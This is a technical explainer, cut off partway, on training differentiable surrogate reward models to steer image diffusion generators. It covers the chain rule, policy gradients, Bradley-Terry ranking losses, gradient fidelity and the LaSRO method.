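# Learned Differentiable Surrogate Rewards for Guiding Image Generators

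## What is a surrogate reward, and why does it need a gradient?

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. They learn by imitating a huge collection of captioned images, and can produce a convincing photograph of three cats when the user asked for four. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish et al., 2025) lists wrong object counts and colours among the typical failures, and attributes them to a training objective that favours likely images over those that match the prompt. A common remedy is a second stage of training, in which a scoring procedure, called the reward, grades the generator's images and an optimiser adjusts the generator to raise those grades.

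A surrogate reward is a neural network that stands in for the original scoring procedure. Researchers train it to rank images the same way, but with a gradient, which the original may lack. The gradient describes how the score would change if each number in the image changed slightly, and calculating it takes little compute. The optimiser uses it to determine which way to move. Without a gradient, it has to generate images and infer a direction from their scores.

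### From noise to latent to pixels

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models. Training corrupts real images with random noise, and a network learns to undo the corruption. In one common version, called rectified flow, a clean array $z$ at noise level $t$ becomes

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is an array of random Gaussian numbers, so that $t=0$ is clean and $t=1$ is pure noise. (Other versions use other weights in place of $1-t$ and $t$.) The network receives $z_t$, the level $t$ and the prompt $c$, and it predicts the noise or some equivalent quantity. Training shrinks the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise, uses the prediction to remove a little of it, and runs the network again on what remains, typically for dozens of steps.

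Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels to a compressed representation. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody notices, and a diffusion model that works on pixels spends computation on all of it at every step. So they first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder network $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array, the latent $z = E(x)$, and its decoder network $D$ reconstructs the image from the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image 512 pixels square becomes a 64 × 64 grid with several numbers at each position. The diffusion model then learns to produce latents, using attention layers to take in the prompt, and a single pass through the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

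The autoencoder is usually a variational one, a VAE. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, explains what the variational part adds. A plain autoencoder imposes no structure on its latents, and one picked at random often decodes to nonsense. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each entry and draws the latent as

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon .$$

A penalty that grows as this distribution departs from a standard normal distribution keeps the latent space smooth and free of holes. Rombach and colleagues apply only a slight penalty, enough to stop the latents from spreading out arbitrarily.

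The formula for drawing $z$ is called the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, which does not depend on the network's parameters. Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $z$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The same trick applies beyond the VAE to an entire image generator. Once the starting noise is fixed, the finished latent is a differentiable function of the generator's parameters.

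Dozens of network passes per image are slow, and step-distilled generators cut the number to between one and a few. The latent consistency models of Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Consistency Models*, are a good example. An existing diffusion model, the teacher, defines a deterministic path from each noisy latent to a clean one. The new model, the student, learns a function $f_\theta(z_t, c, t)$ that jumps from any point on the path straight to its clean end. In each training step:

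1. Noise goes into a real latent, which gives a point on a path.
2. The teacher moves that point some way towards the clean end.
3. The student predicts the clean latent from the noisier point, and a slowly updated copy of the student does the same from the cleaner one.
4. The loss penalises any difference between the two predictions.

The model's form also forces $f_\theta$ to return clean inputs unchanged. Without this constraint, a student could minimize the loss by producing the same output for every input.

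A distilled model can produce an image in one pass. To produce an image in two steps, the sampler adds fresh noise to the first result and runs the model again (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*). *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists newer one-step designs, including MeanFlow and Drifting Models, that need no teacher to distill from. For a reward gradient, distilled and teacher-free models are much alike because both turn noise into a latent in a short computation.

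### Which rewards have gradients

A reward $r(x, c)$ takes an image and a prompt and returns one number. A neural network trained to compute that number is called a reward model. The best-known reward models for images predict human preferences. Annotators look at two images for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the winner the higher score. Lamba and colleagues describe ImageReward, which was trained on 137,000 such comparisons, and the Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), which is based on 798,090 choices. Some scorers are much simpler. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses an aesthetics predictor that is a linear function fitted to 176,000 human ratings. It takes features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

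All of these are differentiable end to end, so standard software can compute the gradient $\nabla_x r$. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. A small move of the whole image in the gradient's direction raises the score more than an equally small move in any other direction.

Plenty of useful rewards offer nothing of the kind. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives the rule for a counting reward,

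$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number that a detector finds in the image. If the prompt asks for four cats and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. Brighten one pixel slightly and the detector still finds three, so the reward is still 0.75 and the gradient is zero. The same holds for nearly every small change. Then at some point a smudge in the corner crosses the detector's threshold for a fourth cat, and the reward jumps to 1. A function made of flat ground and cliffs gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

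Text recognition, like counting cats, gives a discrete result. A recognition model turns the lettering in the image into a string of characters, and a rule compares the string with the words in the prompt.

A reward can lack a gradient even when the model behind it is smooth. Jia and colleagues use a vision-language model (a network that takes in an image and text together and replies in text) to check whether each object in the prompt exists in the image and whether it has the right attribute. They count a "yes" as 1 and anything else as 0, and the reward is the average. This rounding destroys the gradient. An earlier version of the reward averaged the model's raw output score for "yes", which varies continuously. Black and colleagues lose the gradient when their vision-language model writes a description of the image, which a text metric then compares with the prompt. Word choice is discrete,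 so most small changes to the image leave the description unchanged.

Whether a reward counts as differentiable depends partly on how much work someone is willing to do. *DOLLAR* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites JPEG compressibility, the size of the image file after compression, as a reward without a gradient. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless includes compressibility among the rewards it optimises by gradient, and notes that many rewards have a differentiable implementation or approximation. But somebody has to devise each approximation by hand, and it is not obvious how to do so for a reward such as "reads correctly as a shop sign". With a learned surrogate, a model is trained to approximate the reward, so nobody has to design the approximation by hand.

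Even when a reward model is differentiable, its gradient may be unavailable in practice, because the model's owner only offers scores through a web interface or because the gradient calculation does not fit in memory.

### The chain rule

Write the generator as a function $z = G_\theta(\epsilon, c)$, with starting noise $\epsilon$, prompt $c$ and parameters $\theta$. Suppose that a reward $R(z, c)$ scores the latent directly. The aim is to raise the average reward

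$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon}\big[R(G_\theta(\epsilon, c), c)\big],$$

and the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z R(z, c)\right].$$

The right-hand factor is the reward gradient at the latent. It has one number for each latent entry and gives the direction in which the latent should move to increase the reward. The left-hand factor is the derivative of the generator, which records how each latent entry responds to each parameter. Their product has one number per parameter, and the optimiser takes a small step in that direction. The left-hand matrix would be too large to write out, so the product is computed by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks. It starts from $\nabla_z R$ and works backwards through the generator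 layer by layer.

Now suppose that the reward reads pixels, as nearly all the reward models above do. The decoder then sits between the latent and the score, and the gradient picks up another factor:

$$\nabla_z\, r(D(z), c) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x, c), \qquad x = D(z).$$

Clark and colleagues do this with Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, so the gradient passes back through the reward model, then the decoder, then the sampler. Backpropagating through each network takes memory, because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. The decoder takes a lot, since its last layers work at full image resolution. Ding and colleagues, who generate video, want to keep both the decoder and the large pixel-space reward model out of the backward pass.

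The computation needed to backpropagate through the generator depends on the number of sampling steps. A 50-step sampler applies the same network 50 times, and a full gradient has to pass back through every application. A one-step generator needs only a single pass back through the network, which is one reason reward gradients work well with step-distilled generators.

### Learning from scores alone

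The alternative is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which does not differentiate the reward. The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) classifies reward fine-tuning methods by whether they use the reward model's gradient.

Black and colleagues treat the steps of the sampler as a series of random decisions. At each step the model proposes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner latent, and the sampler draws from a Gaussian around it. The probability of every draw is therefore known exactly. With $K$ steps, numbered downwards so that $z_0$ is the finished latent, the gradient of the average reward is

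$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c)\; r(D(z_0), c)\right].$$

The reward enters this formula only as a number that multiplies the other terms, so counters, text readers and file sizes can all serve as rewards unchanged. The update makes the draws that led to an image more likely if the image scored well, and less likely, or at least less favoured than others, if it scored badly.

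Policy-gradient estimates are noisy, as a toy generator shows. Let the latent be a single number $z = \theta + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and let the reward be $z$ itself. The correct gradient is 1, and the chain rule returns 1 on every draw. The policy-gradient estimate for the same draw is $(\theta + \epsilon)\,\epsilon$. Its average is also 1, but with $\theta = 3$ it is negative whenever $\epsilon$ falls between −3 and 0, which is almost half the time. Practical algorithms first subtract an average reward, which here leaves $\epsilon^2$ and so fixes the sign. This helps less in higher dimensions. If the latent has 10,000 entries and only the first affects the reward, the estimate still pushes each of the other 9,999 in a random direction, and these pushes cancel only when averaged over many images. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training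 of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real training runs, where the updates point towards better images on average but a significant proportion point the opposite way.

Policy gradients also need randomness in the sampler, and step-distilled generators have little of it. Jia and colleagues note that the second step of a two-step consistency model is deterministic. That step has no probability to raise or lower, so its term drops out of the policy gradient, which then covers only the first step.

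Clark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "discards useful information" wherever a gradient is available. That seems right, but the policy gradient has the advantage of working with the target reward itself. Its estimates are noisy but correct on average.

### Supplying the missing gradient

A surrogate is a second, differentiable network $R(z, c)$ trained on data from the target reward. It is meant to make the chain rule usable when the target reward does not allow it. To create the training data, the generator makes several images for a prompt, the target reward scores them, and a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring image form a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry loss then trains the surrogate to score the winner above the loser. This requires only forward passes through the target reward, and through the decoder if the surrogate takes latents as input. After training, $\nabla_z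 R$ replaces the missing $\nabla_z r$ in the chain rule.

The surrogate learns the target's ranking but not its actual scores. This is usually enough, because the optimiser needs only the direction of improvement, and its step size can be set separately. In the cat example, a network trained on many pairs should give a gradually rising score as the smudge in the corner turns into a fourth cat, even though the counter's output doesn't change until the threshold. This isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how the network interpolates between its training examples. The surrogate's gradient can be computed exactly, but where the surrogate approximates the target poorly, that gradient can point in a useless direction with no visible sign of trouble. Compared with policy gradients, it is less noisy but more biased.

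The same recipe can be used to learn from human labels or to imitate an existing scorer, such as a counter, a text reader or a large preference model. ImageReward is an example of the first use. People supplied the comparisons, and the network is the only version of their judgement that can score a new image. The loss and the network can be identical in both cases, but the supply of labels differs. Human comparisons cost money and cover only the images that people happened to see. An existing scorer can label as many new images as the computing budget allows, including images from the generator as it changes during training. Anyone can also run that scorer on a new pair to check whether the surrogate agrees. With human labels, a similar check requires going back to the annotators or using pairs held out from training.

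A surrogate reward often imitates a reward model that itself imitates human judgments, which leaves the generator two approximations away from what people actually think. Jia and colleagues train a surrogate to imitate ImageReward and deliberately ignore the gradient that ImageReward could have provided. Ding and colleagues use an existing pixel-space reward model to guide a small one that works on latents, in large part to save memory.

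In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol steered diffusion models with the gradient of an image classifier, a technique called classifier guidance. They trained the classifier on noisy images so that it could judge unfinished ones. Models that score images by human preference instead of class label followed in 2023, including ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, which was trained on the open Pick-a-Pic collection of user choices. That same year Clark and colleagues, among others, used the gradients of such models to update the generator's own weights. In late 2024 Jia and colleagues introduced LaSRO, which uses a surrogate on latents to train two-step image generators, and a month later Ding and colleagues introduced a latent surrogate method for video. *TDM-R1* (2026) uses a surrogate for few-step generators that can also score latents partway through sampling. Like classifier guidance, *Alignment of Diffusion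 Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It steers the generator with a separately trained guidance network, which accepts any reward, "whether differentiable or not".

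## How does a loss on ranked pairs produce a usable gradient?

A preference pair contains no gradient, and the loss depends only on the surrogate's scores for the winning and losing latents. The reward gradient $\nabla_z R$ that the finished network will supply is therefore not tested during training. Whether this gradient points in a useful direction depends on how tightly the rankings constrain the slopes of the function that reproduces them.

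### The Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to sports teams, consumer products and academic journals. Every item has a score, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that one item beats the other. For a winning latent $z^w$ and a losing latent $z^l$,

$$p = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = R(z^w, c) - R(z^l, c), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

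Training looks for the surrogate that makes the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss as standard for image reward models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

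The sigmoid's derivative is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R(z^w,c)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R(z^l,c)} = 1-p .$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The gradient with respect to each score has magnitude $1-p$, the probability that the surrogate assigned to the wrong outcome.

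| Score gap $\Delta$ | Win probability $p$ | Loss | Weight $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Pairs that the surrogate ranks the wrong way round have a large effect on training, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

The simplest surrogate shows how this turns into a direction in latent space. Fix the prompt and let $R(z) = w \cdot z$, a weighted sum of the latent's entries. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

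$$w + \eta\,(1-p)\,(z^w - z^l).$$

But $w$ is also the reward gradient, since $\nabla_z (w \cdot z) = w$. So apart from its starting value, the reward gradient is a running total of winner-minus-loser differences, with more weight on the pairs the surrogate ranked wrongly. If winners tend to have a larger third entry than losers, the gradient acquires a positive third entry. In a deep surrogate with a linear head, the head's weights accumulate differences in the backbone's features instead of the raw latent entries, and the chain rule carries those weights back through the backbone to the latent.

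### Why a sigmoid?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind the formula. Each item has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each item's reward and picks the item with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the win probability is the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. If the difference is Gaussian, the win probability follows Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, $p = \Phi(\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

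For most pairs, the choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone hardly matters. Thurstone's curve, stretched to $\Phi(\Delta/1.7)$, matches the sigmoid to two decimals at gaps of 0.5 (0.62) and 2 (0.88). The curves differ in the tails. When the surrogate has a pair wrong by 6 points, the Bradley-Terry weight is about 1.0, its maximum, while the stretched Thurstone weight is about 2.2 and keeps growing with the error. Mislabelled pairs therefore do more damage under Thurstone's model. However, its Gaussian has an explicit width, which a method for noisy latents can tie to the noise level.

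Neither explanation applies to a surrogate that imitates an object counter, because the counter has no biases and always gives the same result for the same input. The Bradley-Terry loss still works as a training objective, but it no longer estimates a real probability, and this affects the size of the gradient.

### Offset and scale

The loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant $b(c)$ to every score for prompt $c$ leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. The constant does not affect $\nabla_z R$, because it does not depend on $z$.

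The scale of the scores is harder to pin down. Human labels set it because annotators disagree. If 62 out of 100 annotators prefer one image, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a gap of about 0.5, because a larger gap raises the loss on the 38 labels that disagree by more than it lowers it on the rest. A deterministic scorer labels a given pair the same way every time, so if the surrogate ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores always lowers the loss. Multiplying them by 4 turns a gap of 0.5 into 2 and reduces the loss from 0.47 to 0.13. Multiplying by 20 instead makes the gap 10 and the loss about 0.00005. The scores therefore keep moving apart, ever more slowly, until training stops, and the reward gradient grows by the same factor.

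This problem also arises in offline model-based optimisation, where researchers search for a good protein, material or robot shape using only a fixed set of past measurements. They fit a surrogate to the measurements and climb its gradient, much as one does with images. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, found that different ranking losses gave outputs on different scales, so no single step size suited them all. To correct for this, they run the trained surrogate on the whole training set, then subtract the mean of those predictions from its output and divide by their standard deviation. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do the same but use a different loss, $\max(0, \beta - \Delta)$ with $\beta = 0.4$, which has zero gradient once the winner leads by more than $\beta$.

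Jia and colleagues normalise the surrogate's scores during the generator's training by subtracting a moving average, dividing by a moving 90th percentile of the centred scores, and capping the result at 1. They add this reward to the generator's original distillation loss with fixed coefficients, so without normalisation, doubling the surrogate's scores would double its influence. But the cap makes the offset matter again, because an image whose normalised score exceeds 1 contributes no gradient. If the moving average runs across prompts, as it seems to, even poor images could reach the cap for a prompt with a high constant $b(c)$.

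### If the surrogate ranks everything correctly

Suppose that both functions are differentiable and that $R$ orders all images for a prompt exactly as $r$ does, ties included. Then the surrogate's score depends only on the target's score, and $R = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z R = h'(r)\,\nabla_z r, \qquad h'(r) \ge 0 .$$

The two gradients are parallel. One can also see this without the formula. Move the latent in any direction that leaves $r$ unchanged to first order. The order is the same under $R$, so $R$ does not change to first order either. The surrogate's gradient has no component in any of those directions, and the only direction left is that of $\nabla_z r$. (The surrogate's gradient can vanish at a point where the target's does not, as with $R = r^3$ at $r=0$, but it never points backwards.)

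The length of the gradient is still arbitrary, and it can vary between prompts because within-prompt pairs allow a different $h$ for each one. A surrogate with $R = r$ on one prompt and $R = 10r$ on another ranks every within-prompt pair correctly, but it gives the second prompt ten times the weight in the generator's update. Dividing all scores by one global number does not correct this. Comparisons across prompts would help. Sun and colleagues recommend them for human annotation for a different reason, which is that such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are easier to label. An automatic scorer can label them with no more work than any other pair, provided that its scores are comparable across prompts.

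### If it ranks almost everything correctly

Perfect order on all images is a far stronger condition than high pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the surrogate ranks correctly. Take a one-dimensional "image" $x$ between 0 and 1, with target and surrogate

$$r(x) = x, \qquad R(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The surrogate $R$ is the target plus a tiny ripple. The ripple can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.02, so $R$ can misrank a pair only if its two points lie within 0.02 of each other. Two points drawn at random are that close with probability $1 - 0.98^2 \approx 0.04$, so $R$ ranks at least 96% of pairs correctly (the actual figure is about 99%).

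The slope is another matter:

$$R'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

The surrogate's slope ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative wherever $\cos(1000x) < -0.1$, which is about 47% of the interval. The true slope is 1 everywhere. An optimiser that takes small steps up this surrogate climbs to the nearest crest, less than 0.007 away, and stops.

The same surrogate is excellent for choosing among finished candidates. Its highest point lies within 0.02 of the true optimum, so scoring a thousand random values of $x$ and keeping the best would work very well. Tan and colleagues prove that a surrogate with perfect order has its maximum in the same place as the target. Sun and colleagues argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits (choosing one action from a set). Following a gradient requires more than correct order, so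 these results don't guarantee that it will work. Lyu and colleagues concede that even with a correct global ranking, the search can fail because of poor smoothness or unstable gradients.

A gradient describes how a function changes over very small distances, and random pairs of points are rarely that close. As the distance between the two points shrinks to zero, the ripple surrogate's accuracy falls to 53%. A more informative test would therefore use near-identical pairs, such as a latent and a slightly perturbed copy, whenever the target is fine-grained enough to score them differently. Training tends to use pairs that differ more. For their discrete rewards, Jia and colleagues draw six samples per prompt and pair the best with the worst to maximize the difference in reward. The labels are informative, but the two images start from different noise and may have little in common.

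Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, ask how much an imperfect surrogate costs the optimiser. They compare $m$ steps of size $\eta$ up the surrogate with $m$ steps up the true function. The final true scores differ by at most

$$m\,\eta\,\ell\,(1+\eta\mu)^{m-1}\,\max_x \lVert \nabla r(x) - \nabla R(x) \rVert ,$$

where $\ell$ limits how fast $r$ changes and $\mu$ limits how fast its gradient changes. The bound contains the error in the gradient and no term for the error in the values. In the ripple example $\ell = 1$, $\mu = 0$ and the largest gradient error is 10. With $\eta = 1/m$ the bound is 10, on a target that only ranges from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing.

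Since nobody can observe the target's gradient, Hoang and colleagues get at it through pairs. The difference between two values equals the gradient added up along the line between them:

$$r(x') - r(x) = (x'-x)^{\top}\int_0^1 \nabla r\big(x + s(x'-x)\big)\,ds .$$

The surrogate is trained so that its gradient, added up in the same way, reproduces the observed difference. In a test on a 44-dimensional function, its gradient error was about the same as ordinary regression's on inputs like the training data and clearly smaller on inputs from a different distribution. For small datasets, *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) first trains the surrogate this way on synthetic functions.

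Gradient matching reduces to regression on score differences if the surrogate outputs a single score and the integral is computed exactly, because the integral then equals the difference between the surrogate's two scores. This loss would also barely penalise the ripple, which is never off by more than 0.02. Ruling out a ripple requires close pairs or a preference for smooth functions. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) penalise the surrogate's sharpness directly and report improvements of up to 9.6%.

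Ouyang and colleagues steered a diffusion model with the gradient of PickScore but could not find a good guidance strength, because weak guidance made no visible difference and strong guidance produced artefacts. They attribute this to a reward landscape that is not smooth. When they train their own guidance network, they add a loss term that compares the guided model's denoising direction with the direction derived from preferred images. This supervises the gradient itself.

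Pairwise accuracy can also rise while a network gets worse at matching images to captions. Su and colleagues examined HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 that was trained on more than a million pairs, and the vision-language model it was built from. Preference training raised accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs from 56.6% to 66.8%. But accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell which of two captions with the same objects in different arrangements fits an image. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style and flaws as well as in content, so a network can rank many pairs by looks alone. If an image showed three cats instead of the four in the prompt, the gradient of such a network would presumably improve the lighting rather than add a cat.

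### Directions that the data never cover

The linear surrogate can rank every generated pair correctly while its gradient points mostly towards latents that the generator has never produced. This can happen if the latent has two entries, $a$ and $b$, but the generator only produces latents with $b = 0$. Every winner-minus-loser difference is then zero in the second entry, so training adjusts the weight on $a$ but leaves the weight on $b$ at its random initial value. If training ends with weights of 1 and 3, the gradient is $(1, 3)$, which points mostly along $b$.

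Many small leftover weights do as much harm as one large one. If one of 10,000 entries has an informative weight of 1 and each of the others has a leftover weight of 0.1, the uninformative part of the gradient is ten times as long as the informative part. A penalty on large weights would shrink the leftovers in this linear case. They are harder to find in a deep network because the missing directions are combinations of entries, such as faint textures that no natural image contains.

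Adding to $R$ any function that is zero on all generated images leaves the loss unchanged but can change the gradient. Training a generator with this gradient multiplies it by the generator's derivative, which removes changes to the image that no adjustment of the parameters could produce. This protection is only partial, because a large network can learn to produce images outside its former range.

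Lyu and colleagues give a bound on ranking error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the training data. The error itself may not grow with the bound, but it did rise with distance in their experiment on a two-variable test function. They trained three surrogates on the worst 60% of the designs, and the ranking error of all three rose as they included points farther from the data. Image generation has the same problem, because the generator rarely makes the images that would score highest. However, an automatic scorer can keep labelling new images during the search. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) calls this kind of querying of the true function active black-box optimisation. Jia and colleagues update their surrogate on the new labels. Without such updates, the generator can drift towards images where the surrogate's errors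 are largest.

### Targets without a slope

The argument from perfect order assumed a differentiable target, and a cat counter is not differentiable. A surrogate that reproduced the counter's order exactly, including ties, would give the same score to every image with three detected cats. It would be as flat as the counter, so its gradient would be zero. To provide a useful gradient, the surrogate has to rank some tied images above others.

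Bradley-Terry training allows the score to vary among images with the same number of cats, because tied pairs have no winner and are left out of the data. The loss requires only that images with four cats outscore images with three. A continuous network's score must rise somewhere between the two, but a steep rise at the detector's threshold would satisfy the loss as well as a gradual one.

Uncertainty makes a gradual climb more likely. Let the target be a step, 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, and average it over Gaussian jitter of width $s$. The result is $\Phi(x/s)$, which has a slope everywhere. At $x = -1$ the slope is 0.11 for $s = 0.5$, but for $s = 0.1$ it is less than $10^{-20}$. A blurrier view of the target gives a gradient that reaches farther from the threshold. Ouyang and colleagues rely on an effect of this kind. Their guidance network receives a noisy latent $z_t$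 and learns by regression to predict

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(z_0, c)/\beta) \,\big|\, z_t, c\big],$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. Many clean images are compatible with one noisy latent, and the proportion of them with four cats can vary smoothly even though the count itself cannot.

This also complicates the usual standard for a good surrogate. Hoang and colleagues assume that the target is either differentiable or close to some differentiable function, and they define the target's gradient as the gradient of the closest such function. For a step, a steeper sigmoid is always closer, but its gradient is useless over more of the range. Within a tie there is no true gradient for the surrogate to match, so the only test is whether following the surrogate's gradient eventually raises the count.

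The surrogate's slope between tied images may depend on its earlier training. Jia and colleagues start their attribute-checking surrogate from one that has already learned to imitate ImageReward over 30,000 steps, then train it on the new reward for another 2,000. Between images with equal attribute scores, its gradient may well still reflect ImageReward to a considerable extent. That is probably a sensible default, but it would make an improvement in general image quality weak evidence that the surrogate has learned anything about attributes.

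### Ranks or scores?

An automatic target returns numbers, so the surrogate could be trained to predict them with the loss $(R - r)^2$. This regression fixes the surrogate's offset and scale, but it also uses part of the network's capacity to learn how hard each prompt is, which is irrelevant to the gradient because it does not depend on the latent. If images of a red apple average 0.95 and images of four cats beside three dogs average 0.3, a network can remove much of its error just by recognising hard prompts. Comparing pairs of images from the same prompt cancels this difference between prompts. With human choices, there are usually no scores to predict.

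The best comparative evidence comes from offline optimisation. Tan and colleagues trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and found that squared error on unseen high-scoring designs did not predict the quality of the final design. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between low error and a good result ranged from −0.57 to 0.24. The correlation was higher on every task, by 0.36 on average, for a measure of how well the surrogate picked out the top designs, though it exceeded 0.3 on only two tasks. Replacing squared error with a ranking loss called ListNet, while keeping plain gradient ascent, improved results by 1.7% to 4.3%, in several cases by less than the spread between seeds. Their complete method had the best average rank among 22 methods, at 2.2, compared with 8.0 for gradient matching.

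Lyu and colleagues add a theoretical argument for ranking losses. To misrank two designs whose true values differ by $\gamma$, a surrogate must be wrong by at least $\gamma/2$ on one of them. A small regression error therefore guarantees good ranking, but the guarantee weakens as $1/\gamma^2$ when good and mediocre designs have similar true values. Their bound for ranking losses has no $1/\gamma^2$ factor. The argument compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors, so it makes the advantage of ranking plausible but doesn't establish it. The experiments also use small networks on robot shapes, superconductors and DNA sequences, which are very different from image latents.

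There is a further reason not to read these results as a victory for bare win-or-lose labels. The two losses that did best for Tan and colleagues, ListNet and RankCosine, both use the sizes of the target scores and not only their order. For a list of two images, ListNet reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss with a soft label. Instead of treating the winner as certain to win, it assigns the win a probability $q = \sigma(r^w - r^l)$ and minimises

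$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is smallest at $\Delta = r^w - r^l$. This fixes the surrogate's scale and stops the scores from drifting apart, and the per-prompt constant still cancels. The target's scores need a suitable divisor, because a counting reward that rises from 0.75 to 1 gives only $q = 0.56$, while dividing the scores by 0.1 first gives $q = 0.92$. Soft labels also add tied pairs to the training data, with $q = 0.5$. These pairs provide extra information when the target is smooth, but when it is a counter, they push the surrogate towards reproducing the flat regions that made the counter useless as a guide.

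## How does the full method run, step by step?

LaSRO (Latent-space Surrogate Reward Optimization) introduced the surrogate method for one- and two-step image generators. Jia and colleagues released it in November 2024 and presented it at CVPR 2025. Training has two stages. First, a surrogate learns to rank a fixed generator's latents in the same order as the target reward ranks the decoded images. Then the generator learns to raise the surrogate's score by following its gradient, while the surrogate keeps training on the generator's newest images.

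### Why policy gradients struggle with two steps

The generator is a latent consistency model, so a single network $f_\theta$ performs both steps. Leaving out scaling factors,

$$z^{(1)} = f_\theta(\epsilon, c, 1), \qquad \tilde z = z^{(1)} + \epsilon', \qquad z^{(2)} = f_\theta(\tilde z, c, 0.5),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $\epsilon'$ is fresh noise that the sampler adds halfway. Both $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are clean latents that decode to complete images, though $z^{(2)}$ usually looks better.

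A policy-gradient method learns by trying variations and comparing their rewards, but this sampler produces little variation. Once the prompt and starting noise are fixed, $\epsilon'$ is the only source of randomness. Jia and colleagues illustrate the effect with the prompt "astronaut riding a horse". From one starting noise, the undistilled model's 50-step sampler produces a wide range of pictures. The distilled model's pictures become more alike as the number of steps falls from eight to four to two, and with one step they are identical.

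The deterministic second step also drops out of the policy gradient, as already noted. Writing out the full gradient of the average reward shows how much goes missing:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid \epsilon, c)\; r(D(z^{(2)}), c)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r\big(D(f_\theta(\tilde z, c, 0.5)), c\big)\big].$$

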